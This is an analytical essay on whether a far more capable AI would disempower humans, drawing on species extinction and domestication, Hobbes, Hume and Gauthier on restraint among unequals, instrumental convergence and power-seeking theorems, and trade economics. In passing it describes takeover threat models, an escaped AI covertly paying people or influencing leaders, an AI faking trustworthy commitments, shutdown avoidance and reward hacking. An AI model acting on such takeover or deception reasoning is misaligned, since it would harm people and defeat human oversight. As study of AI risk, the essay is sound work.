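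Like the answer to Davis's objection about brain size, the forum post attributes human dominance to crossing a threshold. According to the post, there is no good reason to be, say, 90% confident that a second threshold separates AI from humans. Yudkowsky infers from the growth of brains over the last few million years of human ancestry that each addition brought increasing returns. If so, the benefits of more intelligence had not run out by the time humans appeared. But the returns that matter in evolution are surviving offspring, and these could increase steadily without a second jump in power.

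### How AI differs from the next species

Developers choose how to train an AI and can test it before they release it, whereas gorillas did not design humans. In Carlsmith's words, "we get to build the aliens in question." How much this helps depends on whether developers can give the AI the right aims. Conitzer's *Ant aligned humans* includes imagined memoirs by people whose goals match those of ants. In the first, the narrator rushes to spear an anteater and cares far more about killing it than about his own safety. Conitzer tries several kinds of alignment and finds none that would completely satisfy the ants. Unlike ants, people can explain what they want and correct a bad first attempt, at least while the AI is too weak to prevent it.

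Developers can also inspect an AI's internal workings and test it in thousands of invented situations, while gorillas cannot read a human's reasoning. Carlsmith cautions that understanding what developers see inside the AI is harder. He also expects a sufficiently superintelligent AI to know people better than they know themselves. And he expects developers to have trained it to seem human, whereas gorillas never had to deal with humans who could convincingly imitate them.

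Gorillas could not negotiate with early humans or restrict their weapons. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues that whether humans keep control of AI depends on how fast it develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain their use, and how well humans cooperate politically and economically. Governments and companies can affect all of these before an AI becomes dominant. Laws would help most during that period, when they apply to the companies building AI, because a dominant AI could ignore them.

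The last difference is motive. Ngo observes that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence. Natural selection gave them that drive, but an AI gets its aims from training and might be highly intelligent without wanting to control anything. Russell thinks the drive would appear anyway, because a machine with almost any objective has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. His argument is plausible for an AI that plans far ahead in pursuit of a fixed goal, but less so for one that only completes its current task.

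The human case shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one. Humans didn't have to set out to rule gorillas for this to happen, and the gorillas' greater strength didn't prevent it. But a single case can't be used to estimate how likely humans are to lose control to AI, especially when the two cases differ in so many ways. Ngo argues that this uncertainty is no reason to neglect the risk, and borrows a comparison from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people should prepare even if they doubted it. Ngo also warns against applying this argument to probabilities far below 1%.

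The analogy is even less useful for predicting timing. *Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 200,000 years ago and foraged until taking up farming about 12,000 years ago. Developers can replace an AI model within months, so the human timetable doesn't indicate how long a similar change would take with machines.

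## How dominant humans treat weaker species

Humans helped to wipe out the mammoth, bred cattle by the billion, took dogs into their homes, hired guards to protect mountain gorillas and failed to eradicate rats. Humans can outthink all five animals, so weakness alone doesn't determine what happens to a species. The circumstances that led to these different outcomes may better predict how a dominant AI would treat people.

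### Five outcomes

Most of the extinctions people have caused were side effects of other activities. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, only 11 survived the last 50,000 years, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*. The losses were worst in Australia and the Americas, where humans were newcomers, and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside human ancestors for far longer. Climate is a poor explanation, because it had already swung widely many times without killing off so many large animals. But probably no hunter was trying to exterminate a species. People killed large animals for food. The kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years, so each generation may have noticed little change. Prehistoric artists often painted the largest animals around them, which suggests that people could admire a species while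 destroying it.

The large species that survived also became much rarer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the past population sizes of 139 living species from their genomes and found that 91% had declined. It estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92 to 95% over 50,000 years.

Habitat loss now causes much of the damage, though a farmer who clears a forest usually has nothing against the animals in it. *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026), a Serbian news report on the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), reports that 50,633 species are at risk of extinction, or 28% of those the IUCN has assessed. In 2025 the IUCN found that 61% of bird species were declining, mainly because of farming and logging.

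Farming has instead increased the numbers of a few species. In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues estimated that the world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and its people about 390 million. All wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, half as much as domestic pigs. The wild figure is uncertain, with a range of 13 to 38 million tonnes, because researchers have population estimates for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and modelled the rest. But even the top of that range is a small fraction of the weight of livestock.

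The imbalance is fairly recent. In the 1850s, wild land and sea mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). The combined weight of people and domestic mammals has since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals now weigh 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where the study's lead researcher works.

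Cattle have a greater total weight than any other mammal, but people decide when they breed, where they live and when they die. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct, and its Indian form survived only as a domestic animal. Likewise, a large human population under a dominant AI would be weak evidence that people were living well or had much control.

People treat dogs better. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that dogs weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, similar to all wild land mammals combined. Biologists class dogs as a subspecies of the grey wolf, which people shot, trapped and poisoned across much of its range. Dogs were willing to live with people and help them, while wolves ate their sheep. Companionship can also harm dogs. People have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, because owners liked the look.

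Other animals live in the wild under human protection. Mountain gorillas increased from about 680 in 2008 to just over 1,000 in 2018, as rangers removed snares and vets treated injured animals. It is hard to say how much of this protection comes from affection, since tourists in Rwanda pay $1,500 each for an hour with the gorillas. Sei whales bring in much less tourist money, but Grepinet (2026) reports in *Longtemps en danger d’extinction, le rorqual boréal refait surface* that their population has tripled in fifty years, helped by the ban on whaling. In Europe, wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the 1960s and beavers by more than 16,000%, which *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* attributes to greater public tolerance. These percentages are so large partly because so few animals were left. Protection often comes late, and blue whales were probably more than ten times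 as numerous before industrial whaling as they are now.

Some animals persist even though people would gladly be rid of them. Rats and house mice live so densely in cities that Greenspoon and colleagues left them out of their count of wild mammals. Mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

The best-known failure to remove a pest is the emu cull that Cegłowski mentions, the Emu War of 1932. Some 20,000 emus were eating wheat in Western Australia, and the army sent Major G. P. W. Meredith with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. After about a month, Meredith claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds, a ratio of exactly ten rounds per bird that makes the figures suspect. The emus' reputation as victors is a little unfair, because the government later paid bounties, and hunters claimed 57,034 of them in six months of 1934. Machine guns were a poor way to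 kill scattered birds, and since then nobody has wanted to remove emus enough to keep paying for it.

### Deliberate eradication

People have sometimes managed to eradicate a species they badly wanted gone. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million. In 2011, international agencies declared the end of rinderpest, a virus that had killed enormous numbers of cattle. Both viruses had traits that made them easier to eradicate. Smallpox infected only people and produced an obvious rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. Rinderpest could not persist in wild animals once vaccination had removed it from cattle.

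Female New World screwworms, flies whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, usually mate only once. American scientists exploited this by breeding the flies in factories, sterilising them with radiation and releasing so many that most wild females mated with sterile males and laid eggs that never hatched. Over about half a century, this cleared the fly from the United States, Mexico and Central America. A plant in Panama had to keep releasing millions of sterile flies every week to stop it from returning, but the screwworm got past this barrier in 2023 and was back in Mexico by late 2024.

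Humans sometimes fail to eradicate a species even when they try. In 1955 the WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria, but it abandoned the goal in 1969, after mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT and money ran short. Smallpox no longer spreads among people, but one American and one Russian laboratory still keep the virus.

When humans try to eradicate a species, the last few survivors are usually the hardest to find. An AI that wanted to exterminate people would face the same problem, because people live on every continent and would try to hide. But an AI could take control of humanity's future long before it found the last survivor, so the difficulty of complete eradication gives people little protection against losing control.

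### What made the difference

Much of what happens to ordinary wild animals depends on how far their needs overlap with those of humans. *Distribution and Extinction of Ungulates during the Holocene of the Southern Levant* found that gazelles were the most common wild hoofed animal at archaeological sites in every period studied, so people must have hunted them constantly. Yet their range held up better than that of other hoofed animals. Gazelles don't depend on forest and can live on open farmland, so felling trees did them little direct harm.

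A hyperhuman AI would need electricity, metals, land and cooling, but not food. An AI with modest needs could get these without depriving anyone. One that kept expanding might cover farmland with solar panels and starve people without wanting to hurt them. Its needs would therefore overlap little with people's at first, but much more later if they kept growing.

Being useful to a dominant species doesn't reliably protect a weaker one. Mammoths were useful to hunters, but a band that spared one might only have left it for the next band to kill. Cattle have owners, who lose money if the herd dies out. A single dominant AI would be more like an owner, because nobody else could take what it spared. It would have a reason to keep people alive for as long as it needed them.

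An AI would no longer need human workers once machines could maintain themselves. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that until then, an AI that had escaped human control could pay people and companies to work for it, or covertly influence political leaders.

Humans would be harder to remove than any other species. Emus scattered when the shooting started, but people can also work out who is shooting and sabotage the supply of bullets. Humans are weaker than rats in one respect, because most people depend on farms, power grids and water systems that an opponent could attack from a distance.

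Slow breeding makes animals more vulnerable to extinction. In *Determinants of loss of mammal species during the Late Quaternary 'megafauna' extinctions*, Johnson (2002) tested whether large animals died out because they were large or because they bred slowly. Johnson compared extinct and surviving species in nine groups of mammals. The weight above which at least half the species died out varied from under 10 kilograms in lemurs to more than 350 kilograms in deer and cattle, but the breeding rate at that weight was nearly the same in every group, at about 0.98 offspring per female per year. Once Johnson accounted for breeding rate, size did not help explain which species died out.

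Johnson then looked at 29 living species that breed more slowly than this. Nearly all are active at night or live in places where people would have trouble finding them, such as trees, forests or burrows. The only three without such protection were the American and European bison, which hunters almost exterminated in recent times, and a spiny anteater.

The breeding rates of the extinct species are estimates from living relatives, so the threshold is approximate. *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna* found no sign that slower-breeding species died out earlier in Sahul, the ice-age continent that joined Australia to New Guinea. Breeding speed may still have influenced whether a species died out, but this finding makes it look less decisive.

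Humans would score very badly, because about 130 million babies are born each year to roughly three billion adult women. That is about 0.04 per woman, less than a twentieth of Johnson's threshold. The low birth rate would matter most in a slow decline, in which an AI's activities killed slightly more people each year than were born. In a conflict that lasted weeks, breeding even as fast as rats wouldn't help.

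The last variable is whether the stronger party cares. The Levant study credits fifty years of strict legal protection with saving the leopard, wolf, ibex and two gazelle species in Israel, and describes the same species as critically endangered in Jordan and the Palestinian territories. The places differ in wealth and many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law, but it suggests that a deliberate choice can save animals that would otherwise disappear.

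Developers can influence this variable more than any other, through training. But even an AI that cared about people might care in the wrong way, as dog breeders did when they bred for flat faces. It might keep people safe, but in a form they would never have chosen.

### Invasive species or bees

Bengio and colleagues think the closest comparison is with invasive species. A predator and its prey occupy different niches, and the predator depends on some of its prey surviving. But AI developers are designing systems to do what people do, which puts AI in the human niche. When an invader with large advantages competes with a native species, the native usually ends up with a smaller role, if it survives. They add that people are causing a mass extinction without meaning to, so an AI would not need to be hostile to harm us.

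The comparison works well for intent but less well for niches. Discover Wildlife describes two of Australia's most destructive invaders, and both do their damage mainly by killing native animals rather than taking over their niches. Cane toads, introduced in 1935, poison the native animals that eat them, and one species of monitor lizard has declined by 97% in some areas. Feral cats eat native animals, including about 600 million reptiles a year.

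Competition for jobs is also different from competition for food. An AI that did every human job would make people less useful to it and leave them needing another source of income, but it would not necessarily take anything they needed to stay alive. The niche argument is therefore more relevant to usefulness than to overlap in needs. The direct threat to survival would come from the AI's demand for land and energy, which could grow large whether or not it did human work.

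The opposing argument is that catastrophe is unusual in nature, even between very unequal species with conflicting aims. Most relationships settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. In one example of mutualism, gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young. The wolves leave the young alone, apparently because they catch rodents more easily near the monkeys, which may get protection from other predators in return. Similarly, people could exterminate bees but have good reason to keep them because they pollinate crops. Avoidance is common where fighting would take more effort or risk than keeping away, so a swimmer who meets a jellyfish usually swims elsewhere. People are indifferent to most plankton and have little effect on them.

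On this view, an AI's greater abilities are no reason to expect a worse result, because they would make it easier to avoid people or find work for them as well as to destroy them. Destruction also tends to get harder as it continues, because the survivors adapt. An AI that wanted more electricity might find it easier to build new power stations than to fight over the existing ones.

The argument is right that destruction is only one option and that an AI would compare its drawbacks with those of the alternatives. Whether its claim about frequency holds depends on which species you count. Most species that the IUCN has assessed are not at risk of extinction, and there are far more species of plankton than of elephants. But about 47% of living mammal species weighing ten kilograms or more are at risk, and others are already extinct. Humans belong with these larger mammals because they are also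 big, breed slowly and need a lot of land.

History also suggests that greater ability changes the mix of outcomes. Since the 1850s people have become much better at growing food, moving about and communicating, which could have made it easier to leave wild animals alone. But the total weight of wild mammals fell by about 70%, because people used much of their new ability to support more people and livestock. Indifference is safe for the weaker side only while the stronger side needs little or gets what it needs elsewhere.

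A dominant AI would have reason to avoid people at least while they can still fight back, because they would be hard to remove. Their usefulness favours mutualism, but mainly until machines can build and repair other machines. After that, an AI that kept expanding and didn't care about people would act more like an invader than a beekeeper. An AI that wanted little might leave people alone for a very long time, and one that cared about them could protect them even after they stopped being useful.

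## Whether restraint requires rough equality of power

Concern for the weak can restrain the strong even when the weak cannot defend themselves, but several political philosophers have doubted that anyone should rely on it. They think agents hold back from harming others only while those others can hurt or help them, so rules of conduct hold among rough equals and lapse once one party becomes far stronger. If they are right, a dominant AI would treat people well only as long as it found them useful.

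### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes started from the claim that people are nearly equal by nature. The weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence is only experience, "which equal time equally bestows on all men." Since everyone is vulnerable, everyone has a reason to agree to give up the freedom to attack others if they do the same, and to set up a sovereign who punishes anyone who breaks the agreement.

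The rough equality of body and mind that Hobbes saw among people might not hold for an AI. A system with copies in many data centres has no single body to attack, and one that thinks a thousand times faster than a person does not gain experience at the same rate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), restated Hobbes's point about bodies by observing that even the strongest must sleep at times. An AI does not sleep, though it does need electricity. Hart added that states are much less equal than people, which is one reason international law has such weak sanctions.

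Hobbes also writes in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, that a man of "Power Irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. In his account, people gave up their natural right to rule one another only because none of them could enforce it. Hobbes was explaining God's authority, but the reasoning applies to any irresistible agent. His imaginary ruler also defends his subjects, so an unconstrained ruler need not be cruel.

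Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a species living among humans that was rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist or make people feel its resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice. They would have no property rights, because they would keep their possessions only by human permission. Human compassion would be "the only check, by which they curb our lawless will."

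Hume's account of justice implies that justice requires rough equality of power. He describes it as a set of conventions, mainly about property and promises, that people keep because everyone gains from them. The strong gain nothing from extending these conventions to creatures that cannot disrupt them. Humans beside a hyperhuman AI could be in the position of those creatures. If the AI were kind, they might live comfortably while keeping their houses and savings only with its permission.

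Hume's real examples fit this account less neatly. He says that Europeans, because of their superiority over Native Americans, were tempted to imagine that they stood in this relation to them, and then threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. So the gentleness that Hume thought would remain did not always last. He also says that men could overpower women if they united, but that women often win a share of rights by breaking up the men's alliance. A weak party can sometimes divide the strong, but people could not do this to a single AI whose copies all had the same goals.

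David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) turned the thesis into a theory of rational choice. Gauthier argues that self-interested agents do better if they become "constrained maximisers", who keep their agreements with others of the same kind even when cheating would pay, because others will then make deals with them that they would not make with a known cheat. But he accepts that where one party is much stronger and would gain most by coercing the other, his theory gives it no reason to refrain. He also places animals and severely disabled people outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

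### What the strong owe and what they do

Many philosophers take that last result as evidence against the theory. Immanuel Kant held that people owe respect to any rational being, whether or not it can help or harm them, so on his view Hume's weak but rational creatures would have full moral standing. Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), objects that justice as mutual advantage gives the least protection to those who need it most. He prefers justice as impartiality, which asks what terms people could accept without using their bargaining power. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), traces the problem to the assumption that the parties to a social contract are roughly equal. This assumption excludes many disabled people and all animals, whose claims she bases on dignity instead.

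These are good objections to Gauthier's account of what the strong owe, but they don't show that the strong will meet their obligations. A dominant AI could have a genuine duty not to take people's homes and still do so, just as a conqueror could in Hobbes's day.

Societies spend a lot on people who can neither repay them nor retaliate, which casts doubt on the prediction that agents will show restraint only toward those of roughly equal power. Self-interest explains part of this spending, since anyone may become disabled and most disabled people have relatives who vote. But it explains little of the money people leave in their wills to distant strangers or animal sanctuaries. Some agents do restrain themselves because of what they value, even when the other party has no power to check them.

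In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard thought that the trend towards social equality had depended on people having roughly equal intelligence, and that intelligent machines would end that equality. People must accept the competitive motives that evolution gave them, but they can design a machine's motives, so Hibbard wanted governments to regulate those motives.

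### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined three ways intelligence could lead to kindness and judged none reliable without deliberate design.

On the instrumental route, a clever agent treats others well because it sees the benefits of doing so. *Benevolence* (Joshua Fox, 2012), an encyclopedia entry that draws on the paper, lists the benefits that people get from cooperating: favours in return, a good reputation, the trust that comes from seeming truly altruistic, and approval instead of punishment. All of them depend on how others react. Fox concludes that an AI has these reasons to be benevolent only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is, since a much more intelligent AI would not care about the rewards and punishments they could deliver.

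Bengio and colleagues argue that negotiation works between two parties who can each destroy the other, such as two nuclear powers, but stops working when one finds a way to destroy the other safely. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) compares the costs and benefits of returning favours, and argues that far more capable AIs would probably find little benefit in cooperating with us, much as people find little benefit in cooperating with ravens and rarely do so.

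Restraint probably doesn't require rough equality of power. A weak party can give a strong one a reason for restraint if it can affect something the strong one wants by an amount that matters to it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models people who cannot escape a much stronger AI but still keep part of what they make, because they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. Instrumental reasons for restraint can therefore remain even when power is very unequal, but they disappear if the AI no longer needs anything from people and has nothing to fear from them.

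The second route is a lasting disposition. An agent might make itself trustworthy because being trusted benefits it, as Gauthier's constrained maximisers do, and then remain trustworthy after that benefit has gone. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes how an AI could make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal, one it wants for its own sake, and let others verify the change. An AI that did so while still weak might keep its promises to people after becoming dominant.

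In Gauthier's model, suppose that two agents get 2/3 each if they cooperate and 1/3 each if they don't, and that a cheat who exploits an honest partner gets 1 and leaves the partner with 0. If half the population is honest, honesty is the better strategy only when the chance that two honest agents recognise each other is more than three times the chance that a cheat fools an honest one. But suppose one agent is strong enough to get 2/3 without cooperating. Honesty then gains it nothing, however well others can read its character, because it would get no more from cooperating than it gets alone.

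An AI on its way to dominance may still need to make deals with others, so the best time for it to bind itself is early. But people would have to be able to tell a real commitment from a fake one, and an AI that expected to become dominant would have every reason to fake one. The commitment would also not last if the AI could later delete its disposition to keep it.

The third route is for a superintelligence to come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox's entry, crediting Kant, describes a moral shift in which people who began by cooperating for advantage learn to value kindness in its own right. Fox thinks a powerful AI is unlikely to make this shift, because an agent that replaces its goals will usually achieve less of what it wants now, and so has a reason to keep them. Bostrom makes the same argument but allows exceptions, such as an agent that already wants to become compassionate.

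Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, replied to a talk that Fox gave on the paper. Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, agrees that developers should engineer benevolence and never assume it, but disputes three of Fox's arguments:

- Fox used horses as an example of animals that people treat as they please because horses cannot punish them. Cannon answers that the animal rights movement is growing. It is, but horses did not force anybody to start it. The movement is evidence that values can restrain the strong, and does little for the instrumental route.
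- Cannon doubts that a superintelligence would pursue a goal so hard that it destroyed the conditions for achieving it. Could it go on winning at chess, or making money, in a world it had wrecked? This may protect people where the goal needs them. It would not protect them from an AI that wanted to eliminate cancer, since a world without people has no human cancer.
- Fox expects an AI's goals to stay fixed because they would not conflict as human goals do. Cannon points out that existing programs already have competing goals and adjust to context. This is his best objection, and Fox's prediction does seem too confident. But goals that can change could move away from benevolence as easily as towards it.

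Cannon was most interested in another of Fox's arguments, that most complex goals would leave no room for people because we could survive in only a narrow set of the vastly many possible arrangements of the universe's atoms. Developers don't pick goals at random, so this is less alarming than it would be if they did.

### What a dominant AI would want

Hall asks what a hyperhuman AI would want. His answer, in the later chapter on virtuous machines, relies partly on instrumental reasons for good behaviour. He says that criminals tend to be less intelligent than other people, and that cheating benefits the cheat only in the short run. An AI that expected to live indefinitely could never be sure of hiding a crime for long enough. These are reasons for honesty in a society that can punish cheats or refuse to deal with them. Hall concedes that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans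 do, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours.

He has a better argument about what he calls invariants, traits that an AI would keep while it improved itself. He says an AI that could guarantee its own trustworthiness would not give up that ability, so developers should start with such traits. But trustworthiness is valuable to an AI only while someone's trust is useful to it. A final goal would last longer, since an AI has a reason to protect its final goals whether or not anyone else is watching.

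Bostrom's answer to Hall's question begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could want only to calculate the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis generalizes Russell's point about resources and off switches. It holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32, if checking didn't require it to sacrifice anything it cared about. An AI that cooperated with people because this produced more digits of pi would destroy them once doing so produced more digits than cooperating.

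Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that leading defences of convergence fall short of what this worry requires. He separates three claims:

1. Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

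Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, and he thinks that its defenders mostly support the weaker claim that power would help an AI achieve its goals.

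One defence is that developers will build misaligned AIs. Thorstad accepts that they will, to some degree, but an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. The defence works only if the AIs care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else enough to outweigh that concern.

The usual evidence comes from agents that exploited badly chosen rewards or learned the wrong goal. When researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer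 quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define its power in state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

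V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is its reward for being in s now, and E averages over the reward functions it might have. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values the next period's rewards relative to this period's. Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state gives at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

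In a simple example, a very patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with four places where it could stay for good. Across all the ways to assign five different rewards to these five end points, shutdown gets the highest reward in only one-fifth of cases. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, since an agent could want to keep its options open to save whales. He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either developers have an easy fix, or the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

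Thorstad's last and strongest objection is that the number of bad ways to arrange an agent's values does not show how likely any of them is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more bad arrangements without making any of them likelier. Training does not rearrange an AI's values at random either. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also complains that such theorems often describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to moral reasons.

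Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) make a related complaint about the standard argument for AI risk. They say it uses general intelligence to explain how machines would surpass us, but then assumes a narrower intelligence that only finds ways to achieve given goals. An AI with general intelligence might question its goals.

The best response to Thorstad is to grant that convergence alone proves little, but to question how reassuring that is. An AI can understand a moral reason without acting on it. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung argues that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good its moral judgement. GPT-4o's refusal is evidence that it knows the right answer, but weaker evidence of what an AI would do if it could act unopposed and had something to gain.

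Thorstad also asks his opponents to prove more than the case of a dominant AI requires. A single agent that would seek catastrophic power is enough if it becomes dominant, so they need not show that a wide range of agents would do so. Carlsmith's point that an easy takeover needs little motive would then apply, unless the AI cared about something that its expansion would damage. Thorstad's scruples about the bank are an example. His argument does not show that an AI would have such scruples, but his opponents still have to say how likely it is to lack them.

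Moral scruples could restrain a dominant AI even if no one else had the power to check it. An AI that valued human freedom would try to keep that value, because it would have reasons to protect its goals, and this would benefit people. But an AI with a subtly wrong idea of human welfare would protect that mistake just as carefully, so developers have to find such mistakes while they can still change the AI against its will.

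## Whether trade with weaker agents restrains a stronger one

An AI with no moral scruples might still leave people alone if it gained by trading with them. Economists have known for about two centuries that a country can profit from trade with a partner that is worse at producing everything, and optimists often apply this result to humans and AI. The economist Noah Smith argues that gains from trade could keep people in work alongside far more capable machines, provided the machines don't compete with them for scarce resources. Much of the disagreement is about whether the machines would compete with people for them.

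### Hot dogs and buns

A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. David Ricardo illustrated the idea in 1817 with English cloth and Portuguese wine. Yudkowsky, who doubts that it would protect anyone from a superintelligence, explains it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does:

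| Hours of labour needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania spends 30 and 20, or 50 in all.

Now suppose Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both countries eat as much as before, but Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

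Freedonia and Sylvania both gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog therefore benefits both sides, and in the example they trade at 2. Comparative advantage doesn't determine where the price falls in that range. If Freedonia can dictate terms, it will offer barely more than 1.5 buns and keep nearly all of the gain.

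A very large Freedonia would change the result. Restrepo (2025) notes in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter on the economics of advanced AI, that a large enough country keeps producing both goods and so sets their relative price. Freedonian buyers competing for Sylvania's few hot dogs would bid the price up to 2.25 buns, the number Freedonia gives up to make a hot dog itself. Sylvania would then get the whole gain from trade, so Freedonia would lose nothing if Sylvania disappeared. This is a problem for the hope that trade will restrain an AI, because the stronger side has the least reason to keep the weaker side around when the weaker side is getting its best price.

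### Horses and Native Americans

Ricardo's argument compares trading with being left alone. It assumes that both parties will survive, that neither can seize what the other owns, and that each can live on what it earns.

Comparative advantage did not protect horses after the car and the tractor arrived. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, puts their number on American farms at almost 26 million in 1920 and less than 3.4 million in 1958. Horses could still pull as well as before, and they kept a comparative advantage in some light work. In 1956, horse-drawn machines still accounted for about 12% of the planting done with corn and cotton planters. But about two-thirds of the farms that worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days that year, and they had to feed the animals every day.

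Owners decided whether a horse was worth feeding and whether to breed another. Between 1948 and 1958, the number of horses and mules that federally inspected plants slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, equaled about 40% of the decline in their number on farms. The horse population has since partly recovered. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023) puts the American total at 6.65 million, though this isn't quite comparable with the earlier figures, which include mules and cover only farms. Racing, competitions and recreation now support much of the industry, so the recovery is due more to people's enjoyment of horses than to their usefulness on farms.

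Native Americans traded with Europeans on a large scale. They supplied furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts for a time accepted their wampum (shell beads) as legal money. Colonists also bought large tracts of land from them, though often on terms the colonists imposed. Both sides could gain from such trade compared with having no contact, but Europeans could sometimes gain even more by taking the land.

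The Cherokee sold deerskins to British merchants for much of the eighteenth century, which gave the merchants a reason to leave them their hunting grounds. By the 1830s that trade had dwindled, and white settlers in Georgia who wanted Cherokee land for cotton and gold had no such reason. The US Army forced most of the Cherokee to move west.

A conqueror may want the labour as well as the land, as slave owners did. An AI that wanted both would still benefit from giving people the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, but it wouldn't have to pay them the market wage. The workers might keep some bargaining power by working less hard, as in the model of theft and taxation in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*.

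### The price of sunlight

Some optimists argue that an AI would have no need to take anything from people because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky's answer is a calculation about sunlight. The Sun's light spreads out over a sphere, and Earth blocks a disc-shaped patch of it, so the fraction that Earth intercepts is

r² / 4d²

where r is Earth's radius (6.4 million metres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 billion metres). This comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy.

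Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault wouldn't notice the loss, but he has no reason to send the money to a stranger.

People could buy the sunlight only if they offered the AI something worth more to it than whatever it could make with the same light, and only if the AI couldn't get that thing for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do this, since it would mean that they used sunlight better than a superintelligence did, by the superintelligence's own standards.

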